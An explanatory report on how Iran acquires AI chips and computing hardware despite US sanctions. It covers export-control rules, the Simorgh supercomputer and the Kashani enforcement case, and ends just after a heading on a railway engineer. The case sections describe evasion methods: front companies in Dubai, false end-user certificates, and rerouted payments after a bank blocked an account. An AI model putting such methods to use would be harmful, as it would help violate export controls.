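# How Iran Gets AI Chips Despite Sanctions

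## AI chips and the rules that bar sales to Iran

The United States forbids almost all trade with Iran. It also restricts sales of the most powerful computer chips, which modern artificial intelligence runs on. These restrictions covered only China when they began in October 2022, and have covered a much longer list of countries since November 2023. Iran makes no such chips, but its government, universities and companies say they have some, which must have come from suppliers abroad. How the chips travel depends partly on the hardware, since a single card fits in a suitcase, unlike a 130-kilogram server. It also depends on the law, because a dealer in Dubai or Shenzhen who sells to Tehran may break American rules without breaking local ones.

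### Accelerators, gaming cards and small modules

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can do thousands of multiplications at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video games, and AI researchers later found that the design suited their work too. An AI accelerator is a chip that its maker or owner intends mainly for AI. Most accelerators are data-center GPUs. The US company Nvidia leads the market with its A100 (announced in 2020), H100 (2022) and B200 (2024). Another US company, AMD, and China's Huawei sell competing chips.

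A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 shares much of this design but has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. A large model does not fit on one card, so its owner has to split it across several, which makes the speed of the links between cards important. H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, while RTX 4090s use the computer's ordinary expansion slots, at less than a tenth of that rate. A few dozen gaming cards can run mid-sized models and train small ones, but they are poorly suited to training a large one.

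Nvidia's Jetson modules put a processor, a GPU and memory on a palm-sized board. They run a trained AI model inside a camera, robot or drone. Most draw a few tens of watts, though the newest, Jetson Thor, can draw up to 130. Such modules matter a good deal for weapons but add very little to a country's total computing power.

The fastest version of the H100 is a module that mounts on a shared board, usually with seven others. Switch chips on the board give each GPU a full-speed link to all the rest. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build a server around the board, so the usual unit of sale is an eight-GPU server. Nvidia's own model, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Nvidia has also sold the A100 and H100 as somewhat slower plug-in cards, which fit ordinary servers and can be shipped one at a time. A "server" listed on an invoice may hold eight accelerators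 or, like most servers, none.

### Adding up different chips

Buyers on irregular markets buy whatever chips are available, so their purchases mix generations. Analysts total these purchases in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. To convert a chip, they divide its peak speed by the H100's peak speed at the same precision (the number of bits used to store each number). Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the A100 at 312 trillion, so one A100 is about 0.32 H100-equivalents and a server with eight is roughly 2.5.

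| Chip | Kind | Memory | 16-bit operations a second | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Data-center GPU | 180 GB | about 2,250 trillion | 1,000 W | 2.3 |
| H100 | Data-center GPU | 80 GB | 989 trillion | 700 W | 1 |
| A100 | Data-center GPU | 80 GB | 312 trillion | 400 W | 0.32 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 24 GB | 165 trillion | 450 W | 0.17 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Module for robots and drones | 64 GB | about 43 trillion | up to 60 W | 0.04 |

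The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it overstates the performance of gaming cards. Six RTX 4090s count as one H100, but they perform much worse than an H100 when training a large model.

Speed figures are even more confusing when they leave out the numerical precision. Supercomputer builders usually quote speed in petaflops, or million billion calculations a second. An H100 reaches about one petaflops with 16-bit numbers, two with 8-bit numbers, and only 0.067 with the 64-bit numbers that the main supercomputer ranking uses. A "one-petaflops" machine could therefore match one H100 or fifteen, depending on whether the figure refers to 16-bit or 64-bit numbers.

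### The general embargo

The older set of US rules dates from 1995 and covers nearly everything. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers it. The central clause is *§ 560.204 Prohibited exportation, reexportation, sale, or supply of goods* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It bars the direct or indirect supply of goods, technology or services to Iran from the United States, or by a US person anywhere.

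US rules also restrict sales to Iran through third countries. A US seller may not supply a trader in Dubai, for example, while knowing or having reason to know that the goods are specifically for Iran. The eCFR's *§ 560.205 Prohibited reexportation of goods, technology, or services to Iran* covers re-export, the shipment of US goods from one foreign country to another. It bars people who are not US persons from sending controlled US goods on to Iran if they know or have reason to know that the goods are going there. This knowledge test explains much of the behavior in the trade. A distributor who sells to a plausible company in Istanbul and has no reason for suspicion has probably broken no rule, so an Iranian buyer's first task is to hide its identity.

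The US re-export ban also covers foreign-made products that contain enough controlled US goods. It does not apply if those goods make up less than 10 percent of the product's total value, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 560.420 Reexportation by non-U.S. persons of certain foreign-made products*, a reprint of the Treasury rule. A $100,000 machine would therefore be exempt from this ban with $8,000 of such goods, but not with $12,000. The Commerce Department applies its own content test, set out in *Part 734* from its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The threshold in that test is also 10 percent for Iran, compared with 25 percent for most countries.

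A test based only on US content would miss much of the AI chip trade, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators. A GPU shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia has never been in the United States. The Commerce Department's "foreign direct product" rules therefore extend US control to foreign-made items whose makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip qualifies. The eCFR's *§ 746.7 Iran* requires a license to send such an item to Iran from abroad or to transfer it between owners inside Iran. It excludes shipments from certain listed countries.

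The Commerce Department generally refuses licenses for exports to Iran, but it considers humanitarian and civil-aviation requests case by case. It allows none of the standing license exceptions that ease trade with other countries. A seller with OFAC's permission does not also need permission from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to the bureau's *Iran export controls*.

In 2023 the Commerce Department extended its own license requirement to cheap parts that only the Treasury embargo had covered. Investigators had found US-branded components in Iranian drones on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Measures Under the EAR to Address Iranian Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. The rule concerns drone parts and ordinary electronics, not data-center GPUs.

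### What Iranians may lawfully buy

The embargo has an exception for personal communications. OFAC created it in 2013 as General License D and widened it in 2022 as General License D-2, so that Iranians could get online despite their government's censorship. A general license is a standing permission that requires no application. This one covers mobile phones, laptops, tablets, personal computers, consumer modems and routers, along with peripherals and accessories.

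The license covers such hardware only if it belongs to one of two lightly controlled classes: EAR99, for goods that do not appear on the Commerce Control List, and 5A992.c, for mass-market goods with encryption. Data-center accelerators belong to a stricter class, so the license does not cover them. A laptop with a modest gaming GPU appears to qualify as a laptop. A gaming card on its own is harder to classify. It could count as a peripheral or an accessory if its class allows, but the license does not mention graphics cards, and the most powerful ones belong to the stricter class. The license also does not cover hardware for the Iranian government.

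### The advanced-chip controls

The second layer began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, aimed at China, covering advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule and extended its license requirement to dozens of other countries from November 17, 2023. The regulations grade a chip by "total processing performance" (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest class starts at 4,800. The A100, at 4,992, and the RTX 4090 fall just inside it, though the RTX 4090 is on easier terms because Nvidia does not market it for data centers. Lesser gaming cards and the Jetson modules are mostly below 4,800.

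These controls change little for direct sales to Iran, which the embargo already prohibited. They affect the earlier sale, to a dealer in another country who could resell the chips to Iran. If the controls don't cover the dealer's country, the dealer can order a rack of H100s without a license, and there is no violation of US law to detect until the machines are shipped onward. Where the controls apply, that first purchase requires a license, and the dealer has to explain who the end user is.

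The rules also depend on who owns the buyer. The law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that, since the same day in 2023, a subsidiary has needed a license wherever it operates if its parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Iran and China are both in D:5. BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026. Opening a branch in Kuala Lumpur therefore doesn't help an Iranian company buy chips without a license, provided that the seller finds out who owns the branch.

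Until very recently, renting chips was easier than buying them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, so export controls did not stop a foreign data center from serving customers who could not have bought the chips. US cloud companies still could not serve Iran, because the Treasury embargo covers services. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap between renting and buying. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for chips that they know will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. An Iranian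 customer renting a few dozen GPUs from a foreign-owned data center would stay far below the limit.

### Rules for transit countries in December 2026

The same November rule also tightened controls on physical sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The rule restores the earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China (with Hong Kong), Iraq and Oman.

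China is a partial exception in practice. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more memory) and similar chips to China, according to its *News and Updates*.

The United States and Israel struck Iran in June 2025 and began a new campaign of strikes in February 2026. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department eased exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), citing its help in that campaign. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies and approved companies get advanced chips without a license, but everyone else there still needs one. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, lists the Emirati companies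 G42 and Core42 among the approved buyers, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI. The license requirement still applies to little-known trading firms in Dubai, which are more likely to supply Iran.

A Turkish company with no parent in a restricted country can generally buy accelerators without a license, because Turkey has long belonged to the favorable Country Group A:5 and is not among the five countries in the November rule. Sending the accelerators across the border to Iran remains illegal under US law.

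All these country rules concern advanced chips. Ordinary servers, processors and most gaming cards move to Turkey, Malaysia or the UAE with little restriction, and the main barrier to their reaching Iran is the embargo's ban on sending goods there.

### What the UN sanctions added

On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal, and a month later six UN Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force. They require every member state to block supplies for uranium enrichment and ballistic missiles, stop major arms sales to Iran, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They also call on states to inspect suspicious cargo.

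None of the six UN resolutions restored by the snapback mentions AI accelerators. The missile list includes computers only in special forms, such as radiation-hardened machines. A state must also block an unlisted item if it determines that the item would contribute to enrichment or to nuclear-capable missiles. That rule could cover GPUs for a missile institute, but probably not GPUs for a hospital or a bank. The snapback's effect on the chip trade is modest. It gives governments that accept the sanctions a stronger legal basis for inspecting shipments, but Russia and China, the largest source of electronics, reject it as invalid.

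### Smuggling, gray-market resale and the blacklists

US export law applies to goods as well as people, and the US claims that it still covers an Nvidia chip after any number of foreign owners. Other states do not have to accept that claim. Suppose a dealer in Shenzhen sells ten GPUs to a company in Tehran, declares them correctly and pays the duty. The dealer has broken US re-export rules. But unless China controls the export of those GPUs or bans trade with that buyer, the dealer has broken no Chinese law, and Chinese police have no reason to act. Extradition is usually not an option either, because most treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries. The European Union went further in 2018 and banned its companies from complying with the US sanctions on Iran that President Trump was restoring.

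This report therefore distinguishes smuggling from gray-market resale. Smuggling means moving goods across a border in breach of export or customs law, usually with false papers or a hidden destination. Gray-market resale happens outside the maker's authorized channels, often openly, and may or may not be illegal where it takes place. China would regard the Shenzhen dealer's sale as gray-market trade, while the United States would regard it as an illegal re-export. If the dealer falsely labeled the crate "car parts," both countries would consider it smuggling.

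The US government uses blacklists against parties it cannot arrest. Exporters need a license to ship to foreign parties on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the general presumption is that BIS will refuse it. BIS added seven Iranian drone manufacturers to the list in January 2023. A Treasury designation is more severe. It freezes the party's assets in the United States and bars US persons from dealing with it. Foreign banks also tend to drop the party for fear of losing access to dollars.

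Both instruments depend on identifying parties by name, but a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real customer, can be replaced in weeks. The Treasury has for years extended its restrictions to any firm at least half owned by designated parties. BIS adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025, then suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. Neither rule covers a front company whose owner on paper is an unlisted relative of a designated person.

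## The Simorgh supercomputer and earlier university clusters

Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran has built high-performance computers from American processors since 2001, six years after the general embargo began. Its early machines used the same kind of processors as PCs and office servers. Simorgh, which the university opened in May 2021, also has GPUs, but the launch announcements did not name the model.

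### Clusters of ordinary processors

A cluster is a set of ordinary computers, called nodes, that share a network and split one large calculation. Clusters suit a buyer under embargo because the parts are common and can arrive a few at a time from different sellers.

Patrick Thibodeau's Computerworld article *Iranians claim to have built Opteron-based supercomputer* (2007) takes its account of Amirkabir University's early clusters from the website of the university's supercomputing center. Amirkabir's researchers built a 32-node cluster with Intel Pentium III chips in 2001 and an eight-node cluster with Pentium 4s a year later. In 2007 the center announced a much larger machine for weather forecasting, which used AMD Opteron server chips with a total of 216 cores (the calculating units of a processor). The center said it was the fastest computer built in Iran up to then.

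Bahman Javadi, a project researcher, told the Iranian news agency Fars that the cores ran at two gigahertz and the whole machine could do 860 billion operations a second, according to a report reposted as *Iran Makes Mideast's Best Supercomputer (and it runs on Linux!)* (2007). That speed appears to be calculated rather than measured, because an Opteron core of the time could complete two operations per cycle, and 216 cores at two gigahertz would give 864 billion operations a second. A single H100 is nearly 80 times as fast at the same precision.

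### The boxes marked "Thacker"

A photo on the center's website gave the first clue to where the Opterons came from. It showed a man working on a server with a screwdriver, and a stack of boxes behind him with "Thacker" and "U.A.E." handwritten on them. Thacker FZE, also known as Sky Electronics, was an authorized AMD distributor in Dubai. It also described itself as a business partner of Intel and Nvidia.

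The company's spokesman, Anil Clifford, told Thibodeau that it had no customers in Iran. He added that boxes of that size could hold server casings or power supplies made in Taiwan. The photograph was inconclusive because Computerworld's designers found no lettering on the two apparent processors in it, even after sharpening the image.

The center took the gallery down within days, according to IT World Canada's *Iranian HPC centre pulls Opteron photos from site*. Thacker's spokesman said instead that individual Iranians bought "one or two pieces" in places such as the UAE and carried them home. The export lawyer Clif Burns scorned this explanation in *Surprise, Surprise, Surprise!* (2007). He pointed out that Thacker's website had also disappeared, and he considered the source of the chips obvious from the boxes. The boxes are good evidence that goods handled by Thacker reached the center,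 but they don't show that the goods were processors or that Thacker knew where they were going.

AMD replied that it had never authorized a shipment to Iran, directly or indirectly. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about the supercomputer, AMD (2009) said in a letter from its lawyers that it had searched its shipment data from July 2006 onward and found no authorized sale to Iran. For the earlier period, it pointed to records it had given the Commerce Department under subpoena in 2006. AMD also argued that its records "contradict" the reports of an Opteron supercomputer.

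AMD's records would show a sale to a distributor in Dubai as a legitimate sale to Dubai, even if the distributor then resold the chips to Iran. In its letter, AMD mentioned "rare occasions" on which it had caught distributors or customers reselling to embargoed countries. Five days later, the SEC's Blye (2009) replied that the staff had finished its review and had no further comments. This closed the inquiry without determining how the chips had reached Iran.

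US officials already suspected that goods were reaching Iran through the UAE. In March 2007, a Commerce Department official had told the Senate about a possible new category of "diversion countries" that would face tighter controls. The Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected that buyers would get their goods from countries other than the United States.

Like Amirkabir, the Aerospace Research Institute of Iran had Opterons. Computerworld reported in 2009 that the institute, which designs research rockets, listed a 96-core Opteron machine on its website. Valerie Lincy of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, who found the listing, warned that the institute's work on motors and staging applied directly to ballistic missiles. AMD repeated its earlier denial and said it would pass the information to the Commerce Department.

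In 2011 Iran announced two more supercomputers, one of them at Amirkabir. The larger could do 89 trillion operations a second, or 0.089 petaflops, according to claims reported in *After Stuxnet attacks damaged its computer systems, Iran tries for an IT comeback via supercomputing* (2011). A post on Slashdot (2011) noted that the builders had not submitted a test result to the TOP500, the main ranking of supercomputers.

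### The launch of Simorgh

The university unveiled Simorgh, named after a mythical Persian bird, on May 16, 2021. It had a capacity of 0.56 petaflops and would reach one petaflops in two months, according to the state news agency IRNA, as reported by Al Jazeera (Motamedi, 2021, *Iran unveils its strongest domestic supercomputer*). The project cost a trillion rials, or about $4.5 million, and the government paid half. Officials planned to use the machine for AI, weather and traffic data, image processing, and cloud services for private firms. Until then, Iranian researchers had sent their data abroad and sometimes waited months for results, an official told IRNA.

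IRNA described Simorgh as entirely designed and built by Iranian engineers, but acknowledged that some of its hardware was imported. HPCwire noted that the agency gave no details of that hardware or its origin.

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, examined blurry pictures of Simorgh and thought it could make out equipment from APC, a brand of the French company Schneider Electric that sells racks, power supplies and cooling. It reasoned that this equipment and the US chips inside must have come through illegal channels. HPCwire thought the most likely source was the black market or a trading partner such as China. Tom's Hardware's *Iran Reveals Simorgh Supercomputer, Says Another Is Imminent* said only that the source was unclear. The inferences are reasonable given the embargo, but none of the three outlets identified a processor, a GPU or a seller, so Simorgh's supply chain is less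 well documented than that of the 2007 cluster.

Data Center Dynamics also repeated a claim that Simorgh was 100 times as powerful as earlier Iranian machines. In *Iran inaugurates national "Simorgh" supercomputer*, the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company said it was about 12 times as powerful as the 2011 machine, which agrees with the 89 teraflops announced in 2011. The larger number may be a garbled version of the communications minister's promise at the launch that a successor, Maryam, would be 100 times as powerful as Simorgh.

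### What the announced speed implies

The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company said Simorgh would start at 0.5 petaflops and pass one petaflops at the end of its first phase, both with 64-bit numbers. At that point it would reach 30 petaflops with the 16-bit numbers that suit AI. The company credited "the latest generation of GPUs" but did not say whether these speeds were measured or calculated from the specifications of the parts. Most foreign coverage gave Simorgh's speed without the precision.

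A supercomputer's measured speed can be far below its theoretical peak. A Dell cluster of H100 servers on the TOP500 list has a theoretical peak of 4.33 petaflops, but reached 3.08 on the ranking's test, which solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. Judging by its core count, the cluster has eight servers with eight GPUs each, so one server peaks at about 0.54 petaflops, close to the figure for all of Simorgh at its launch.

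But the H100 did not exist in May 2021. Nvidia's best accelerator then was the A100, which fits the announced figures fairly well. SMU's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD*, a page from a Texas university, lists 20 eight-GPU A100 servers with a total of 1,644 teraflops, or 0.082 petaflops each at 64 bits. Including the GPUs' tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply matrices, roughly doubles that figure. CEITEC's *EXPERIENCE THE SPEED OF NVIDIA DGX*, from a Czech research institute, gives up to 5 petaflops at 16 bits for a server of this type, or half that without a shortcut that skips zeros in the data.

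| Machine | Petaflops, 64-bit | Petaflops, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Simorgh at launch (announced) | 0.5 to 0.56 | not announced |
| Simorgh after its first phase (promised) | just over 1 | 30 |
| One server with eight A100s | 0.08 to 0.16 | 2.5 to 5 |
| One server with eight H100s | 0.27 to 0.54 | 7.9 to 15.8 |

Using the lower A100 performance figures, about 12 servers would reach one petaflops at 64 bits and 30 petaflops at 16 bits. Using the higher figures, about six would. Simorgh's first phase could therefore have had 50 to 100 A100s, equivalent to 15 to 30 H100s.

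The match is suggestive but doesn't prove which parts Simorgh used. A few hundred server processors and a few hundred gaming cards could reach similar totals, with the processors supplying the 64-bit speed and the cards the 16-bit speed. The number of racks slightly favors such a mixture, because a dozen A100 servers need only a few racks and Simorgh had 42. But 42 may have been the number the room could hold. The Amirkabir University of Technology launch note describes a "capacity of 42 racks" that could support 5 petaflops, and a later expansion to 84 racks and 10 petaflops.

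Simorgh was small by any of these readings. When it launched, the world's fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, was more than 700 times as fast.

### Atwood on the official story

In *Artificial Intelligence in Iran* (2025), Blake Atwood, a scholar at the American University of Beirut, uses Simorgh as evidence in a broader argument about Iran's claims of self-reliance. Atwood writes that Iranian officials present AI as proof that the country can overcome sanctions and stand on its own. But Atwood also examines the physical things AI needs, such as data centers, computers and workers, and finds that Iran depends on foreign suppliers and foreign money.

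One example is a large state data center that opened near Tehran in 2020 to support Iran's national internet. Officials named it after Qasem Soleimani, the general whom the United States had killed that January, and a deputy minister praised its completion despite harsh US sanctions. Another example is the Simorgh supercomputer. The minister who opened it called AI a driving force of the future economy and said researchers would no longer have to send big computing jobs abroad. Atwood argues that both projects nevertheless relied on hardware that often had to be smuggled in. A third example is Snapp, Iran's main ride-hailing app, which two German venture capitalists founded with South African money.

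Atwood interviewed five Snapp drivers in the summer of 2023 about cars, phones, heat and traffic. For Simorgh, Atwood relies on press coverage, including its "black market supercomputer" label and its doubtful claim of a hundredfold gain. This is weak evidence that American chips were smuggled, but the article's case doesn't depend on smuggling. IRNA admitted that some of the hardware was imported, which is enough to establish dependence on foreign suppliers, whether or not anyone broke a law.

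Atwood attacks the official claim that Iran is self-sufficient. An Iranian official could fairly answer that hardly any country makes its own advanced processors and that designing and assembling a supercomputer is a real achievement, but in doing so the official would give up the claim to self-sufficiency.

### Newer accelerators at Amirkabir

No public source confirms that Simorgh reached the promised one petaflops or expanded to 84 racks. In an undated announcement, Amirkabir University of Technology set aside a floor of a planned technology tower for Simorgh, which shows only an intention to expand.

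However, the center has acquired newer chips. It rents out computing power under the Simorgh name and is the only public provider of Nvidia's H200 in Iran, according to Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025). Nvidia announced the H200 in late 2023, so these cannot be the GPUs from 2021. The university does not say how many H200s it has or where it got them. A single eight-GPU server, or even one plug-in card, would be enough to support the claim.

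Other Iranian universities are more open about their equipment. Isfahan University of Technology's *The NHPCC* lists AMD's EPYC server processors, successors to the Opteron, and 16 of Nvidia's V100 accelerators. The V100 dates from 2017, and 16 of them equal about two H100s. The university claims 2.24 petaflops for the cluster containing the V100s, but the listed parts could reach that total only if the university counted the V100s' 16-bit speed. The University of Qom lists two Nvidia A40s, another data-center GPU, in *High Performance and Cloud Computing Center @ UQ*.

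The embargo has done little to keep universities from getting ordinary processors. They have built clusters from American chips for two decades, at least one of them with hundreds of cores. They have also obtained American accelerators, but Isfahan and Qom disclose only tiny numbers of them. Amirkabir probably has more but does not say how many, so its case does not show whether Iranian buyers can get accelerators by the hundred or only a few at a time. The government's later GPU purchases offer better evidence on that question.

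## Computing equipment bought through the UAE and Turkey: two US enforcement cases

The sellers of Amirkabir's computers are mostly unknown, but American investigators have documented two other Iranian buyers in detail. One, the technology company of Iran's central bank, bought through companies in Dubai and Turkey, and a manager at the Dubai companies went to prison in the United States. The other is a railway engineering firm in Tehran, whose founder has pleaded not guilty to similar charges. The hardware in the two cases was ordinary storage systems, small industrial computers, power supplies and radio parts. Neither case involves an AI accelerator, though a buyer could order a GPU server in much the same way.

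### The central bank's companies in Dubai

Informatics Services Corporation (ISC) is the technology arm of the Central Bank of Iran. It oversees Shetab, the network that clears electronic payments between Iranian banks, and developed the central bank's digital currency platform. On February 14, 2024, the United States imposed sanctions on ISC, three other companies and three people for supplying the bank with American technology. They had obtained products from more than two dozen US companies, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Network Smuggling U.S. Technology to Central Bank of Iran* (2024).

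A Treasury designation requires no trial, and the announcement included no emails or invoices. Most of the detail comes from an earlier criminal case against Kambiz Attar Kashani, a dual US-Iranian citizen who worked for ISC's companies in Dubai. FBI agent Lauren Harry's *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Arrest Warrant* (2022) relied largely on emails between ISC and those companies but withheld the companies' names. Kashani's *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Sentencing* (2022) named them as Advance Banking Solution (ABS) and All Innovations. The Treasury later designated ABS, so the two cases concern the same network.

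ISC arranged for ABS to be set up around 2011 and All Innovations in 2019. It supplied the capital, covered expenses, made the major decisions and took the profits. On paper, Kashani owned a fifth of ABS and all of All Innovations. But according to *Defendant's Response to the Government's Letter Providing Additional Information* (Kashani, 2022), he signed a power of attorney in October 2019 that let ISC transfer the shares to anyone it chose. ISC's control rested on this document, which was separate from All Innovations' trading license. A supplier who looked up the license would have found a Dubai software and data-processing firm with Kashani as its manager.

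Only two of ABS's 12 to 14 employees worked in its Dubai office, and two of All Innovations' approximately nine employees worked in the office next door. The managing director of both companies worked in Iran, where he was also a mid-level manager at ISC.

ABS was also a certified bureau for SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network that banks use for international payments, and it connected 24 Iranian banks and two Iraqi ones to the network until 2018. The complaint alleged that both Dubai companies appeared to exist only to supply ISC illegally, but in the plea agreement prosecutors accepted that ABS had provided SWIFT services to banks. They later argued that this work was itself a crime for Kashani, because US sanctions law bars American citizens from serving Iranian banks.

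The SWIFT business would have made the front company more convincing, because ABS ran servers, switches and firewalls in the UAE and Turkey and an order for network equipment would not have looked strange. The arrangement also let Iranian banks use computers outside Iran without anyone having to smuggle them into the country.

### From order to delivery

Purchases usually began with an email from an ISC employee, sometimes on behalf of the central bank. In August 2019, for example, an ISC employee asked for six power supplies made by a US technology company with offices in Massachusetts and Texas. A junior employee in Dubai, whom the complaint calls "the Coworker," reported in December that ABS had received them. In June 2020, about ten months after the request, All Innovations hired a courier to take the power supplies to ISC and invoiced ISC.

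The Coworker lied directly to a Brooklyn manufacturer of radio components. In May 2020 an ISC employee, writing from an All Innovations address, asked for prices on several items, including fixed attenuators, which weaken a signal. The manufacturer said in its quote that the parts could not go to Iran. The Coworker then signed a form naming All Innovations as the end user and promising to obey US export law. All Innovations billed ISC in early September, and in February 2021 an ISC employee asked for the Brooklyn company's goods to be shipped to Iran.

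A factory in India made these parts and sent them to Brooklyn for export worldwide. The embargo still applied to them because they were exported from the United States.

The most substantial hardware in the complaint is a set of five network storage systems, which hold data for many computers. ISC ordered them and in July 2020 asked All Innovations to help ship them from a company in Denmark. By January 2021, ISC employees were discussing customs clearance in Tehran. In April 2021 the European transport company required an Iranian import or registration permit, and the Coworker sent documents listing the American products and their destination in Tehran.

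The shipment's papers therefore named Iran as the destination for at least part of the journey. The complaint does not explain what the Danish company knew or had told the manufacturer. US law alone gave a European carrier no reason to treat a crate of storage equipment for Tehran as contraband, so a false destination may have been necessary only for the original purchase.

ISC paid the Dubai companies after they had bought the goods or software. On February 12, 2020, for example, Kashani renewed a software subscription. The Coworker invoiced ISC four days later, and by March 2 All Innovations had received the money. The American seller received payment from a Dubai customer and never dealt with an Iranian bank. The complaint records ISC's payments but not how the money left Iran.

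Banks in the UAE were more suspicious than most of the suppliers. In July 2020 one blocked an All Innovations account. Kashani guessed that two payments to an Iranian employee had prompted the block, and suggested writing a check to a non-Iranian colleague instead. All Innovations' only customers were ISC and ABS, but in August he signed a bank's sanctions questionnaire stating that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had no business in Iran and earned nothing there.

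American companies could detect the software side of the trade most easily. Kashani bought access to an Apple program that lets large organizations build apps for their own staff, then gave ISC the login. Apple required organizations in the program to have at least 100 employees, several times as many as ABS had. In June 2021 Apple warned him by email that someone had started a download in Iran. He did not reply, and three days later an ISC employee asked him for foreign SIM cards so that colleagues could use Apple's software.

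A North Carolina company that sells a version of the Linux operating system found that people in Iran were using ABS's subscriptions and disabled the accounts in March 2020. The Coworker applied again through All Innovations, but the seller worked out that it was related to ABS and refused to quote a price.

This detection worked only because users logged in from Iran. A power supply sends its maker no such signal, and a GPU can run for years without contacting Nvidia, so a seller would have to rely on what it learned about the customer before shipping.

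### The Turkish affiliate and the false certificates

The 2024 designation describes a wider network than the criminal case. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, ABS bought through resellers and falsely claimed to be the final user, while ISC's chief executive, Seyed Abotaleb Najafi, approved the purchases. Another Dubai-based trader, Mohammad Reza Khademi, used his company Freedom Star to move goods from the UAE to Iran. He allegedly supplied false end-user certificates that named other countries as the destination. An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the goods and where, and exporters and customs officers often have little other evidence of either.

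The Treasury accused ISC's Turkish affiliate, Ted Teknoloji, of buying American goods in coordination with the front companies, but did not list anything Ted had bought. It also sanctioned Pouria Mirdamadi, a French-Iranian ISC employee involved in Ted's operations. Kashani's filing confirms that ABS had equipment in Turkey, but it served the SWIFT business and may have been bought separately. The evidence that Turkey was a supply route in this case is therefore much weaker than the evidence for Dubai.

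The Treasury designated ABS but not All Innovations, which had been the main buyer from 2020. A year earlier, prosecutors had told a court that ABS was no longer operating. Kashani's lawyers disputed that, but SWIFT had removed ABS from its list of service bureaus in December 2022. The designation came too late to stop much at the two Dubai companies. It probably mattered more to ISC and the Turkish affiliate, since foreign banks and suppliers could now find both on a US blacklist.

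### What Kashani admitted

Federal agents arrested Kashani in Chicago on January 14, 2022, according to *U.S. Citizen Charged with Conspiring to Provide Electronic Equipment and Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022). He pleaded guilty that June to conspiring to violate the law behind the embargo. The prosecutors' sentencing argument, *United States v. Kambiz Attar Kashani* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), quotes him telling investigators after his arrest that he knew about sanctions "because it's my job."

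The plea left Kashani's role in dispute. He accepted that the attenuators, power supplies and storage systems were part of the conspiracy, but denied any personal role in buying them. He described himself as a junior employee who followed ISC's instructions and received only a salary. Prosecutors pointed out that he ran the bank accounts and had filled in for the managing director. Both sides agreed that ISC had paid for his legal defense.

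After the judge asked whether Kashani had handled anything besides the Apple subscription, Kashani signed a further statement in February 2023, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Kambiz Attar Kashani* (2023) summarizes. He admitted obtaining technology from at least three more US companies for users in Iran between 2014 and 2021, including software for monitoring servers and network devices, and products for data management and network security. He also admitted knowing that All Innovations had bought power and storage products for Iran, a purchase he had mentioned in a business plan he gave to banks when trying to open accounts.

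These admissions make the case unusually strong evidence of how the network operated, but they cover goods from only a few companies. The Treasury's figure of more than two dozen suppliers has not been tested in court in the same way.

Prosecutors asked for 70 to 87 months in prison, the probation office recommended 48, and the defense asked for 13. The judge imposed 30 months, and Kashani agreed to pay a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison*.

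Both the Treasury and the prosecutors emphasized that some of the products were "information security items" under national security controls. That term refers to encryption, not computing power. Kashani agreed with the government that the storage systems probably belonged to class 5A002, which covers equipment with strong encryption. A storage system can fall into that class just because it encrypts the data on its disks. The defense put the power supplies and attenuators in EAR99, the least restricted class.

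Prosecutors argued that the equipment had made Iranian banking faster and more secure, and so made it easier for the government to pay for its nuclear program and for terrorism. They did not claim that it had helped a weapons program directly. The defense replied that the products were few in number and had no specific military use. Both descriptions can be true, and neither suggests that ISC was building a computer for AI.

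### The railway engineer

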